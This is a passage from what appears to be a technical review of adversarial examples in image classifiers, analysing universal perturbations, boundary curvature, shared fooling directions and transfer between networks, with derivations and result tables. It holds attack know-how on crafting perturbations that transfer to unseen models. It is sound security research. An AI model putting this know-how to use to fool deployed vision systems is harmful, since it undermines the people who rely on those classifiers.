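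The singular values of N measure how strongly the normals concentrate in a few directions. The first singular vector is the direction that captures the most of the columns' total squared length, and the square of the first singular value is the amount captured. Each later singular vector does the same among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Since N has n columns of length 1, the squared singular values add up to n. The first square is n and the rest are zero if all the normals lie along one line, while every square is 1 if the normals are mutually orthogonal.

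The singular values fell quickly for CaffeNet, a version of the early network AlexNet, but slowly for a matrix of random columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input contains most of the normals, but they did not estimate its exact dimension. They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the label of nearly 38% of images that had not been used to compute the singular vectors. Random noise of the same length changed the label of 10%, and the universal perturbation changed the label of 85%.

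The 100 singular vectors do not limit the number of adversarial directions at any one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. Random noise typically has to be √d times as long as the minimum fooling distance m, so m is about 50. The budget ε of 2,000 is then about 39m, and the flat-boundary formula (ε/m)² gives roughly 1,500 orthogonal directions for a typical image.

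The same estimate of m helps to interpret the 38%. If the 100-dimensional span contained an image's normal entirely, a random vector of length 2,000 from the span would have a typical component of 200 along the normal, or about 4m. The vector would point towards the boundary half the time, and should cross a flat boundary in about 40% of cases. If the span contained only half of the normal's length, it should cross in about 30% of cases. The observed rate therefore suggests that 100 directions capture most of the normal at a typical new image.

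This is only a rough check, because the distance to the boundary varies between images. The same calculation predicts that random noise would fool almost no images, but the noise fooled 10% of them, so those images must have had much closer boundaries.

### Universal perturbations on other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each universal perturbation on five other ImageNet networks, using the max-norm budget of 10.

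| Source network | Fooling rate on the source | Lowest rate on another network | Highest rate on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
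| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |

The highest rates are between networks with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ by three layers, or VGG-F and CaffeNet. Even the lowest rate, 39.2%, is well above the 10% for random noise, although the 10% was measured on CaffeNet under the ℓ2 norm and the other networks may respond to noise differently.

All six networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so the table can show that similar architectures share more than dissimilar ones, but it cannot separate the effect of the training data from the effect of using deep networks. It also includes only one perturbation per network, so it doesn't show how many universal directions any two networks share.

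### Curvature along common directions

If each image had only a single flat boundary nearby, random vectors from a subspace could fool a network at most half the time. Higher rates require boundaries on both sides of the image.

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for positively curved boundaries, which bend around the image. In both theorems, they measure length in multiples of the minimum fooling distance, which they assume is the same for every image.

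In the flat case, suppose that an s-dimensional subspace contains the normals for almost all images. Then there is a vector v of length at most

√(e s)/δ

(e is 2.718…) such that either v or −v fools the network on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. For a linear model with L classes, s is at most L − 1. The guaranteed length grows with √s, so the theorem is useful only when the normals occupy few dimensions. The researchers found that deep networks' normals typically occupy more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound too large to explain the small universal perturbations they had observed.

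The theorem for curved boundaries makes no assumption about the normals. It requires a subspace in which the boundary bends around almost every image, by at least an amount κ, in most directions. If it does so in all of them, some vector in the subspace fools the network on at least a share 1 − δ of the images, with a length of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/s)/κ + 1/√κ.

The second term is roughly the distance one can move perpendicular to the shortest perturbation before meeting a boundary that curves inwards. The first term allows for random vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary point, and it shrinks as s grows because they do so less strongly in a larger subspace. Adding dimensions therefore lowers this bound but raises the bound for a flat boundary.

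Take 50 dimensions and a target of 90% of images. The flat theorem gives a length of 117 times the minimum fooling distance. With κ = 0.14, the curved theorem gives 5.1. In the theorem's inequality, that κ corresponds to a sphere with a radius of about 3.6 fooling distances. (The accompanying description gives the radius as 1/κ, which is twice as large.)

To test the assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the boundary's curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet, a small convolutional network. They averaged the results and kept the directions with the largest positive average. Near 1,000 new images, the boundary also had positive average curvature in these directions, as long as the subspace they spanned was small enough. It was nearly flat in random directions.

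Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need to fool most of them. Vectors from the span of the normals did worse. At a rate of 85%, a vector v and its opposite −v must both fool the network in at least 70% of cases, which a single flat boundary per image cannot explain. Several flat boundaries on opposite sides of an image could explain it, so the rate alone does not prove that the boundaries curve.

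This is consistent with the negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues found on an ordinary ResNet-50, because a few dozen positively curved directions out of 3,071 would have little effect on the average.

Two networks may share some of the curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used principal angles to compare LeNet's subspace with that of NiN (Network in Network), another CIFAR-10 model. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already matched. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between random subspaces. Along a direction taken from CaffeNet's subspace, VGG-16's boundary also curved around most of the ImageNet images shown. The study gives no fooling rate for one network's curved subspace on another,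 so its evidence for transfer consists of angles and example cross-sections.

### Removing the directions also reduces accuracy

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, investigated what networks use these common directions for. They repeated the curvature calculation for each class, using the boundary between that class and all the others. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction pushed it into the class. For example, on a CIFAR-10 network, either adding or subtracting one pattern changed a label from bird to frog. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had little effect.

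The score curves along a given direction had nearly the same shape for most images, apart from a vertical shift. This explains how a universal perturbation can work regardless of the rest of the image, and why universal perturbations push images from many different classes into a few dominant labels, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed.

Jetley and colleagues then projected whole images onto chosen subspaces and measured accuracy. Keeping a relatively small number of the most curved directions often recovered most of the network's accuracy, while keeping the same number of the flattest directions gave much lower accuracy. Sorting directions by the singular values of a collection of adversarial perturbations produced the same pattern without calculating curvature.

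Attacks depended on the same subspaces. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, needed much longer perturbations when confined to the directions with small singular values than when confined to those with large ones. The directions in which networks are easiest to fool are therefore largely the ones they use to classify ordinary images, so a defence that discards those directions should also lose accuracy.

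An experiment on AlexNet tested such a defence by shrinking images and enlarging them again before classification, which removes fine detail. The attacker computed perturbations on the unmodified network, so the experiment was also a small test of transfer.

| Image width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original perturbations | Fooling rate, perturbations 5 times as long | Fooling rate, 10 times as long |
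|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels protected well against the original perturbations, which were only just long enough to fool the unmodified network, but lengthening the perturbations restored most of the fooling rate. Even at ten times their original length, they were at most a few percent of the image's length. (The fooling rates for the original perturbations rise as images get smaller, probably because shrinking alone changes more labels.) A test with minimal perturbations can therefore suggest that two models share few directions even when they share enough for reliable transfer.

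### One direction with an adjustable length

In *Universal Adversarial Directions*, Choi and Farnia (2022) used a single direction for all images but let the perturbation's length and sign vary by image, so the perturbations span one dimension.

The adjustable sign changes which direction is best. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient at image i. Adding a fixed perturbation δ to every image raises the average loss by δ · ḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient, so the best choice follows ḡ. If the attacker can instead add τᵢδ and pays a penalty of λτᵢ²/2 for length, the best τᵢ raises the loss by

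(gᵢ · δ)²/(2λ)

after the penalty. The attacker now wants the largest sum of squares, and the first singular vector of the stacked gradients provides it. If half of the gradients point one way along a line and half point the other way, the average gradient is zero, but the first singular vector still finds the line.

Choi and Farnia tested six architectures on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet: two ResNets, DenseNet-121, AlexNet or CaffeNet, VGG-19 and EfficientNet-V2-S. They limited perturbation length to 10% of the average image length, compared with 4% in the 2016 study. On ImageNet, universal directions fooled the network they came from on 90% to 97% of images, versus 56% to 80% for ordinary universal perturbations, which are computed by following gradients.

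The formula for the transfer rate has four terms that resemble true and false positives and negatives, but it simplifies to the share of images whose label changes. The table gives the ImageNet results, with 30 pairs of different networks for each method.

| ImageNet, pairs of different networks | Universal directions | Gradient-based universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cosine between the two networks' vectors | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
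| Transfer rate, range | 45% to 80% | 11% to 64% |
| Transfer rate, average | 63% | 42% |

The networks' first singular vectors are clearly related. Their cosine of 0.13 is small, but two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

Even so, the cosine predicted transfer poorly. The most aligned pair, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, had a cosine of 0.35 and transfer rates of 59% and 67%, while the least aligned pair, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet, had a cosine of 0.13 but higher rates of 71% and 76%. The ordinary perturbations for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had a cosine of 0.00, yet they transferred at 62% and 64%. One likely reason is that each network has many directions that fool it, so a perturbation made for one network can fool a second without resembling the second network's own perturbation.

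A large perturbation could also raise the rates by causing errors regardless of its direction. The gradient-based perturbation computed on ResNet-50 fooled that model on only 56% of images, fewer than the one computed on ResNet-18 did. Either the search on ResNet-50 found a poor perturbation, or much of the effect at this length doesn't depend on direction. Testing random noise of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

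The formula for the transfer rate also doesn't specify which network the researchers used to choose the length and sign of each image's perturbation. If they used the target network, the attack relied on information that a real attacker without access to that network would lack.

The cosines for CIFAR-10 cannot all be correct if each network has one fixed direction. They imply angles of 134° between the directions for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 57° between those for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 43° between those for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Given the last two angles, the ResNet directions can be at most 100° apart. The ImageNet cosines do not have this problem.

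Choi and Farnia also analyzed a game between an attacker and a designer who chooses the classifier. They proved that, under their assumptions, the attacker's best strategy stays within a subspace of r dimensions, where r is the number of directions that can tie for the largest singular value. In their experiments the largest singular value was always unique, so r is 1. But r would also be 1 if a hundred other directions were almost as strong, so the theorem does not measure how many directions two networks share.

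### Bases learned from a dataset

Between a single shared direction and a separate perturbation for each image lies a basis of M shared directions. The perturbation for image i is then

rᵢ = D vᵢ,

where the M columns of D are the shared directions and vᵢ lists how much of each direction image i receives. With M = 1 this is a universal direction, and with M = d it can produce any perturbation.

Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, learned such a basis on CIFAR-10 while favouring combinations of few directions. Once the basis is known, attacking a new image requires only finding its coefficients. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, developed this approach into LIMANS and applied it to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They wanted to combine the high success of tailored attacks on the source network with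 the better transfer of universal attacks, and they report that LIMANS attacks are effective and transfer well.

Adding directions to a basis should strengthen the best attack on the source model, or at least not weaken it, because every earlier perturbation is still allowed. Transfer may not improve, because the added directions may matter only to the source, and an attacker who chooses coefficients on the source will use them anyway. A rise in transfer as M grows is therefore better evidence of shared directions than a rise in success on the source.

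An attacker can test a learned basis on a second network in two ways. The first is the usual transfer test, in which the attacker chooses the coefficients on the source network and applies the resulting perturbation to the target. In the second, the attacker keeps only the basis and chooses new coefficients on the target. Success in the second test shows that the basis contains useful directions for both networks, but the networks may need different combinations of them, so a perturbation computed on the source may still fail on the target.

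The second test needs a comparison with random subspaces, because attacks also succeed within them if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough. By the √(d/s) rule, an attacker confined to 300 random directions needs about 3.2 times the minimum fooling distance on CIFAR-10 and about 22 times on ImageNet. A learned basis of 300 directions that succeeds at twice the minimum distance would therefore be a modest improvement on CIFAR-10 but a large one on ImageNet.

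Even a strong result would not show how many directions a single image has. The basis could contain 300 directions because each image has many, or because each image has only one and it differs from image to image. The theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, which includes universal perturbations as its one-dimensional case, does not determine this number either.

Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, used a greedy algorithm to learn a set of directions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They combine the directions linearly and then apply a nonlinear projection. A projection that clips individual pixel values, for instance, can move the result outside the span of the directions, so the perturbations may span more dimensions than there are directions.

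The space of adversarial perturbations learned on one network reportedly also works for others, and the space of a normally trained network reportedly lies inside that of a robust one. If so, a basis learned on a robust network should be able to represent attacks on a normal network, while a basis from the normal network would miss some directions that fool the robust one. An attacker without access to the target would therefore do better to learn the basis on a robust network.

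The containment also implies that the robust network's space has at least as many dimensions as the space it contains. Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks' class regions have fewer effective dimensions, but both results can be true because they measure different things. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and measured images that a network confidently assigns to a class, whereas Liu and Canu pooled perturbations across a dataset. A robust network could have few fooling directions at each image and still need a large basis if those directions vary more between images.

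Liu and Canu conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why networks trained on the same dataset share adversarial directions, but they would also share them if similar architectures and training methods favoured the same directions. Separating these causes requires networks trained on different data.

### Low-rank perturbations and a change of dataset

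Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied both the network and the data in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*. They took their idea from LoRA, a method that adapts a large language model by changing its weights in only a few directions. They argue that adversarial perturbations are also "low-rank", but they use the term for several different properties.

Their proof concerns the shortest successful perturbation at one image. Under a linear approximation, this perturbation is a multiple of the difference between the score gradients for the right label and a wrong label. A network with C labels has C score gradients at an image, so the perturbation lies in a space of at most C dimensions. Longer perturbations can succeed outside this space. Paiton and colleagues found 50 orthogonal ones on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. The score gradients also change from image to image, so the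 proof does not imply that images share a subspace.

Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a table of pixel values and calculated how an attack changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. They then rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of each perturbation's singular values. The median length needed was 2.44 for the rebuilt perturbations and 2.27 for the originals.

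Singular values computed within one image describe its visual pattern, not how many directions perturbations span in input space. For example, a pattern that changes a single pixel has rank 1, the lowest possible, but a 224 by 224 channel has 50,176 such patterns, all orthogonal to each other. So perturbations that each have low rank can together span any number of directions and overlap by any amount between images.

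*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies a similar analysis to hidden layers. It subtracts a layer's response to the clean image from its response to the perturbed one and finds that a few linear components account for most of the difference. Many separate input perturbations could produce the same change in a hidden layer, so this result is also compatible with perturbations that span many dimensions in input space.

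The attack experiments address more directly whether directions are shared. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on a reference network using a separate set of images. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from it, on those gradients. They attacked a different network with HopSkipJump, which uses only the labels the target outputs and estimates the orientation of the decision boundary by trying random vectors. They generated these vectors by decoding random codes instead of drawing them from the whole input space.

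| Target network | Images used to learn the search space | Reference network | Median ℓ2 length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained only on birds | None (ordinary attack) | None | 1.81 |
| Same | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 0.58 |
| Same | Caltech-101 (general objects) | DenseNet-121 | 0.64 |
| Same | CelebA (faces) | DenseNet-121 | 0.75 |
| Same | Stanford Cars | DenseNet-121 | 0.79 |
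| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | None (ordinary attack) | None | 1.63 |
| Same | Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 1.24 |
| Same | Caltech-101 | DenseNet-121 | 1.32 |
| Same | Caltech-101 | Inception v3 | 1.43 |

Gradients from photographs of faces or cars more than halved the perturbation needed to fool a bird classifier. Images more like the target's own helped more, and increasing the share of bird classes in the ImageNet collection improved the attack further. A shared training set therefore cannot be the only reason that a search space works on another network, although all of these collections are ordinary photographs and probably share many visual patterns.

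HopSkipJump queries the target model throughout the attack, and the learned space only makes its search more efficient. The experiment therefore does not test whether a finished perturbation transfers to a second network. The decoder is also nonlinear, so the size of the latent code does not give the dimension of a shared linear subspace.

The result was less favourable when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a linear basis, the top 9,024 principal components of the same kind of gradients. The attack then did about as well as it did without any learned space. For an input with 150,528 values, a random 9,024-dimensional subspace captures about a quarter of the gradient's length. If the components had captured the target's whole gradient, random vectors from their span would have aligned with it about four times as well as ordinary noise does. The lack of improvement suggests that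 the components captured little more of the gradient than a random subspace would, or that the approximate method used to compute them worked poorly.

This makes it harder to tell what the autoencoder learned. Its decoder is a convolutional network, and such networks tend to produce smooth patterns even before training. Smooth perturbations may be more effective than pixel noise against many image classifiers, regardless of which gradients the autoencoder learned from. Comparing it with an untrained decoder of the same design would show how much of the improvement comes from smoothness alone.

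## What geometry predicts about overlap between two models

Tramèr and colleagues expected higher-dimensional adversarial subspaces to be more likely to intersect. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, repeats this idea when explaining transfer, but neither work derives it. Whether it is true can be worked out precisely if the two models' regions are positioned randomly relative to each other, so that only their size matters.

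### Randomly placed subspaces

Two random planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Two random lines through the origin share only that point. In general, two random linear subspaces of d-dimensional space, with dimensions a and b, share a + b − d dimensions if that number is positive, and otherwise meet only at the origin.

On MNIST, the source network had about 44 adversarial directions, about 25 of which transferred. Random subspaces of dimensions 25 and 44 in a 784-dimensional space meet only at zero, and so do two random subspaces of dimension 250. The chance of a larger intersection jumps from zero to one once the dimensions add up to more than 784.

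Random subspaces of this size are also far apart in angle. A random 25-dimensional subspace captures on average 25/784, or about 3%, of a vector's squared length. If the 25- and 44-dimensional subspaces were random, the smallest angle between them would be about 66°.

A perturbation can fool the target model without lying in any particular subspace, so a fairer comparison uses a linear target whose gradient points in a random direction. We place its boundary 0.75 from the image, the distance at which the flat-boundary formula gives 44 directions for a budget of 5. A perturbation of length 5 then fools the target only if its component along the target's gradient is at least 0.15 of its length. For a random direction in 784 dimensions, this fraction is typically 0.036, and the chance that it reaches 0.15 is less than one in 80,000. We would therefore expect none of the 44 directions to transfer,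 but more than half did. Size alone cannot explain this, so something must have aligned the two networks' error regions.

The hidden layers of real networks are oriented close to randomly relative to each other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the input image transferred between the networks, but perturbations of the hidden activations fooled the network under attack and seemingly no other. The paper models hidden representations as randomly oriented, so the cosine between two networks' directions in H dimensions has an expected absolute value of about √(2/(πH)), or 0.035 for H = 512.

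*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that rotating all of the model's internal features does not change the best directions for attacking its input. Two networks can therefore use unrelated internal coordinates and still respond to the same pixel changes.

### Randomly placed cones

The subspace calculation uses the wrong shape, because the perturbations that fool a linear model fill a cone. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, worked out when two randomly placed convex cones share a direction. They measure a cone C by its statistical dimension,

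δ(C) = the average of ‖Π(z)‖²,

where z is a vector of d independent standard normal values and Π(z) is the point of the cone nearest to z. For a linear subspace, this equals the ordinary dimension.

Two randomly rotated cones in d-dimensional space almost certainly share a direction if their statistical dimensions δ add up to more than d, and almost certainly don't if the sum is less than d. The probability shifts from near 0 to near 1 as the sum passes through a range extending a few multiples of √d on either side of d. For a circular cone whose edge makes an angle θ with its axis, δ is close to d sin²θ.

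In a two-class linear model, the fooling directions lie within arccos(m/ε) of the gradient, so

δ ≈ d(1 − m²/ε²).

With an MNIST-sized input and ε = 5m, the cone of fooling directions has a statistical dimension of about 753 out of 784, although it contains only 25 mutually orthogonal directions and random noise almost never lands in it. These facts are compatible because a typical random direction is about 90° from the gradient and misses the cone's edge by only about 11.5°.

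For two models with the same m, the statistical dimensions add up to more than d when

2(1 − m²/ε²) > 1, or ε > √2 m.

Elementary geometry gives the same threshold. Two random gradients in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so if each model's decision boundary is a distance m away along its gradient, a perturbation of length about √2 m reaches both boundaries.

The theorem by Amelunxen and colleagues also bounds the width of the transition. For an MNIST-sized input, the chance of a common perturbation is below 1% at budgets under about 1.27m and above 99% at budgets over about 1.63m. For an ImageNet-sized input, the corresponding budgets are 1.40m and 1.43m.

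Tramèr and colleagues' claim that higher-dimensional adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect holds for cones only over a narrow range. At a budget of m, each linear model has one fooling direction and random cones almost never meet, but at √3 m each model has three and the cones almost always meet. Beyond that, a larger cone makes almost no difference to whether a common perturbation exists, so cone size cannot explain why the fully connected MNIST networks, which had more fooling directions than the convolutional ones, also had more transfer.

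Real error regions are neither circular nor convex, and pixel limits cut off parts of them. The geometric argument still applies to irregular regions if each contains a suitable cone, because enlarging a region cannot remove an intersection. The assumption of random placement matters more, because two networks trained on the same images could easily have aligned error regions.

### Two linear models with a known angle between them

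A common perturbation is of little use to an attacker who cannot find it. The gap between what exists and what an attack on the source finds can be calculated for two linear models. (The derivation is worked out here and does not come from the literature.)

Let both models have minimum fooling distance m, and let their gradients, scaled to length 1, be g₁ and g₂ with cosine c. A unit direction r, scaled to length ε, fools both models if

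r · g₁ ≥ m/ε and r · g₂ ≥ m/ε.

Adding the two conditions gives r · (g₁ + g₂) ≥ 2m/ε. The vector g₁ + g₂ has length √(2(1 + c)), so r must have a component of at least (m/ε)√(2/(1 + c)) along the line halfway between the gradients. The limit on orthogonal directions that follow one gradient applies to this halfway line and gives

k ≤ ⌊(1 + c)ε²/(2m²)⌋.

An attacker who knows both gradients can reach this limit by building a GAAS set around the line halfway between them, using only directions perpendicular to g₁ − g₂. Every direction then has the same component along both gradients. This leaves one dimension of the input space unused, so k can be at most d − 1.

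Now suppose the attacker knows only the source's gradient, g₁. The k GAAS directions each have a component of 1/√k along it and add up to √k g₁. Their components along g₂ must therefore add up to c√k, which is an average of c/√k. All k directions can fool the target only if this average is at least m/ε, so

k ≤ (cε/m)².

Because the set is rotated at random, some directions align more closely with g₂ than others, so the number that transfer can differ from this limit. At ε = 5m and c = 0.5 the limit is six, but on an MNIST-sized input only about three of a set of six would typically transfer. On an ImageNet-sized input, where the random differences are much smaller, nearly all six would.

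The table gives the results for ε = 5 and m = 1, where each model has 25 directions of its own.

| Cosine c between the gradients | Common directions, both gradients known | Limit for a set built from the source alone | Shortest perturbation that fools both | Shortest step along the source's gradient that fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 20 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 | 1.15 | 2 |
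| 0.2 | 15 | 1 | 1.29 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 13 | 0 | 1.39 | 25 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 1.41 | None |

When the two models' gradients are at right angles, the models still share 12 orthogonal fooling directions, but following the source's gradient brings an attacker no closer to the target's boundary. The models share many fooling directions at every cosine in the table, and the cosine between the gradients mostly affects whether an attack on the source finds them.

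At c = 0.5, an attacker who uses all 25 of the source's directions moves the image on average only halfway to the target's boundary along each one, so almost none transfer. With a set of four, most would transfer. In a linear model, we expect more than half of a maximal source set to transfer only if the distance to the target's boundary is less than c times the distance to the source's. The 56% observed for the fully connected MNIST networks suggests that the target was often easier to fool than the source, that the search stopped short of the largest possible sets, or that the networks were far from linear.

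### Why the count and the transfer rate rise together

Both formulas contain (ε/m)². At c = 0.5, doubling the budget from 5 to 10 raises the number of common directions from 18 to 75 and the limit for a source-only set from 6 to 25. Halving m does the same. Images with high direction counts will therefore tend to have high transfer rates even if the number of directions has no effect of its own. Separating direction count from transfer rate would require holding ε/m fixed while varying c, for instance by using training methods that change how similar the two models' gradients are.

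Boundary distances on MNIST suggest that the perturbation budget in the 2017 experiments was large. For two ordinary fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found that the source's boundary was 1.64 away along the attack direction and the target's was on average only 0.32 nearer or farther. A perturbation of length 5 typically goes well past both, which would produce frequent transfer regardless of the number of directions.

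Transfer results on ImageNet also depend strongly on the perturbation budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed seven kinds of attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on three newer networks. At a max-norm budget of 16/255, the attacks' average success rates on those networks ranged from 6.2% to 71.9%. At 4/255, they ranged from 2.8% to 14.3%, although every attack still fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 94% of images.

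Wang and colleagues suspect that large perturbations succeed partly by damaging the image, which would not require a shared direction. Size alone cannot fully explain the success, because the weakest attack, plain projected gradient descent, had the full 16/255 budget and reached only 6.2%. But the other attacks may produce patterns that damage the image more, so the drop at 4/255 doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from shared directions.

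### Common perturbations that one model does not reveal

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved, without relying on dimension, that linear classifiers can share an adversarial direction because of their training data. Among the linear classifiers that label a two-class training set perfectly, the max-margin classifier is the one farthest from its nearest training points. Moving a training point far enough against that classifier's weight vector w* changes the point's label under every other perfect classifier too.

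The proof uses the fact that w* is a weighted sum of training points, Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, no weight aᵢ is negative and the values aᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other perfect classifier with unit weight vector w and offset b,

w · w* = Σ aᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b).

Each yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive because the classifier labels every point correctly, so the sum is positive. Every perfect classifier therefore has a positive cosine with w*.

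The weight vectors of two of these classifiers can still have a zero or negative cosine. If they lie 50° from w* on opposite sides, they are 100° apart, and a step along one model's gradient moves the image away from the other's boundary. Charles and colleagues draw an example in which neither classifier's best direction fools the other. They also extend the result to classifiers trained on independent samples from the same distribution. With high probability, these classifiers have a common adversarial direction that works on a large share of the training points. But the paper's definition of an adversarial direction does not limit the size of the perturbation, so some points may need a large one.

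Tramèr and colleagues built an image dataset with this kind of gap. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, and gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels to have opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s, a pattern that only the quadratic model can use. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations transferred to the other. The sum of the two perturbations fooled both models.

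### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). Pairs of different networks averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, so Liu and colleagues described their gradients as almost orthogonal. Even so, a single step along one network's gradient fooled each of the others on at least 75% of 100 images.

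The step was very large, with a root mean square change of about 23.5 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, or an ℓ2 length of about 9,100. In the linear model, a gradient step can transfer at a cosine of 0.04 once it is 25 times the minimum fooling distance, and at a cosine of 0.01 once it is 100 times that distance. The noise experiments on CaffeNet implied a minimum distance of about 50, which would make this step about 180 times as long, so even a cosine of 0.01 could be enough.

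Results for smaller perturbations are also consistent with this geometry. An optimisation attack with changes of about 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel value fooled the source network on every image, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. These perturbations are roughly 10 to 12 times as long as the estimated minimum distance, which is too short to transfer at a cosine of 0.04.

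This calculation uses a minimum distance from a different network and assumes that boundaries stay flat over a long step. In a cross-section around one image, moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient also reached an error much sooner than moving in a random direction, which a single flat boundary cannot explain. The boundaries of all five networks lined up well in the cross-section even though their gradients at the image did not, so curvature may account for part of the transfer.

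Liu, Chen and colleagues also found perturbations that work on several networks but that attacks on a single network missed. In targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, perturbations computed on one network produced the chosen label on another at most 5% of the time, even when they changed each pixel value by about 31. Perturbations of similar size computed on four networks together produced the chosen label on 63% to 99% of images for each of those four, and on 11% to 46% of images for a fifth network that the attack had not used.

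The geometry of averaging explains some of the gain on the fifth network. If four source gradients have equal length, are nearly orthogonal, and are equally similar to a new network's gradient, the cosine between their sum and that gradient is about twice the cosine for any one of them. This factor grows with the square root of the number of sources.

### Overlap between Fisher subspaces

A recent analysis tries to prove that two models' sensitive subspaces overlap. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, use the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly a small change to the image alters a model's predicted probabilities. For a unit direction v,

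vᵀFv = Σ pᵢ(hᵢ · v)²,

where pᵢ is the probability of label i and hᵢ is the gradient of its logarithm. The k directions with the highest sensitivity span the model's dominant Fisher subspace. The overlap between two models is

Ω = (1/k) Σ cos²θⱼ,

where θ₁ to θ_k are the principal angles between their subspaces. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones.

This subspace differs from the one that GAAS constructs. The probabilities add up to 1, so a model with C labels has at most C − 1 sensitive directions at an image. On MNIST the limit is nine, so the Fisher subspace cannot have 25 dimensions.

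The lower bound on Ω requires both models to be close to a common reference model, in their probabilities and in how those probabilities respond to the input. Let e be a bound on the resulting difference between each model's Fisher matrix and the reference's. Let G be the drop in sensitivity between the reference model's kth and (k + 1)th directions. If e is the same for both models and less than G/3, the bound is

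Ω ≥ 1 − (2e/(G − e))².

The guaranteed overlap is 95% if e is a tenth of G and 56% if it is a quarter. If e is a third of G or more, the bound does not guarantee any overlap.

These conditions are very strict for ImageNet. Their inequalities imply that the bound is useful only if the two models' probabilities differ by less than 2/(3C) for every label, or about 0.0007 with 1,000 labels. Two networks that give the correct label probabilities of 90% and 91% differ by too much. The condition on the models' responses to the input also seems hard to satisfy with gradient cosines of 0.01 to 0.04.

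Overlap would not guarantee transfer even where the bound applies, because sensitivity counts a direction that raises the target's confidence in the correct label as much as one that lowers it. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second result, which requires the source's perturbation to point the same way as the target's gradient within the shared subspace, and the target's gradient to change slowly. If both directions lie entirely in that subspace, the first requirement is a positive cosine between them. Overlap alone does not ensure this, because two models can have Ω = 1 and orthogonal gradients.

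Their attack pushes the source model's predictions away from both its original predictions and the correct label. Adding it to advanced attacks raised average transfer in 33 of 36 cases on ImageNet. Those experiments measured success rates but not Ω, so they support the attack more than the proposed explanation.

### The 25-dimension figure in security testing

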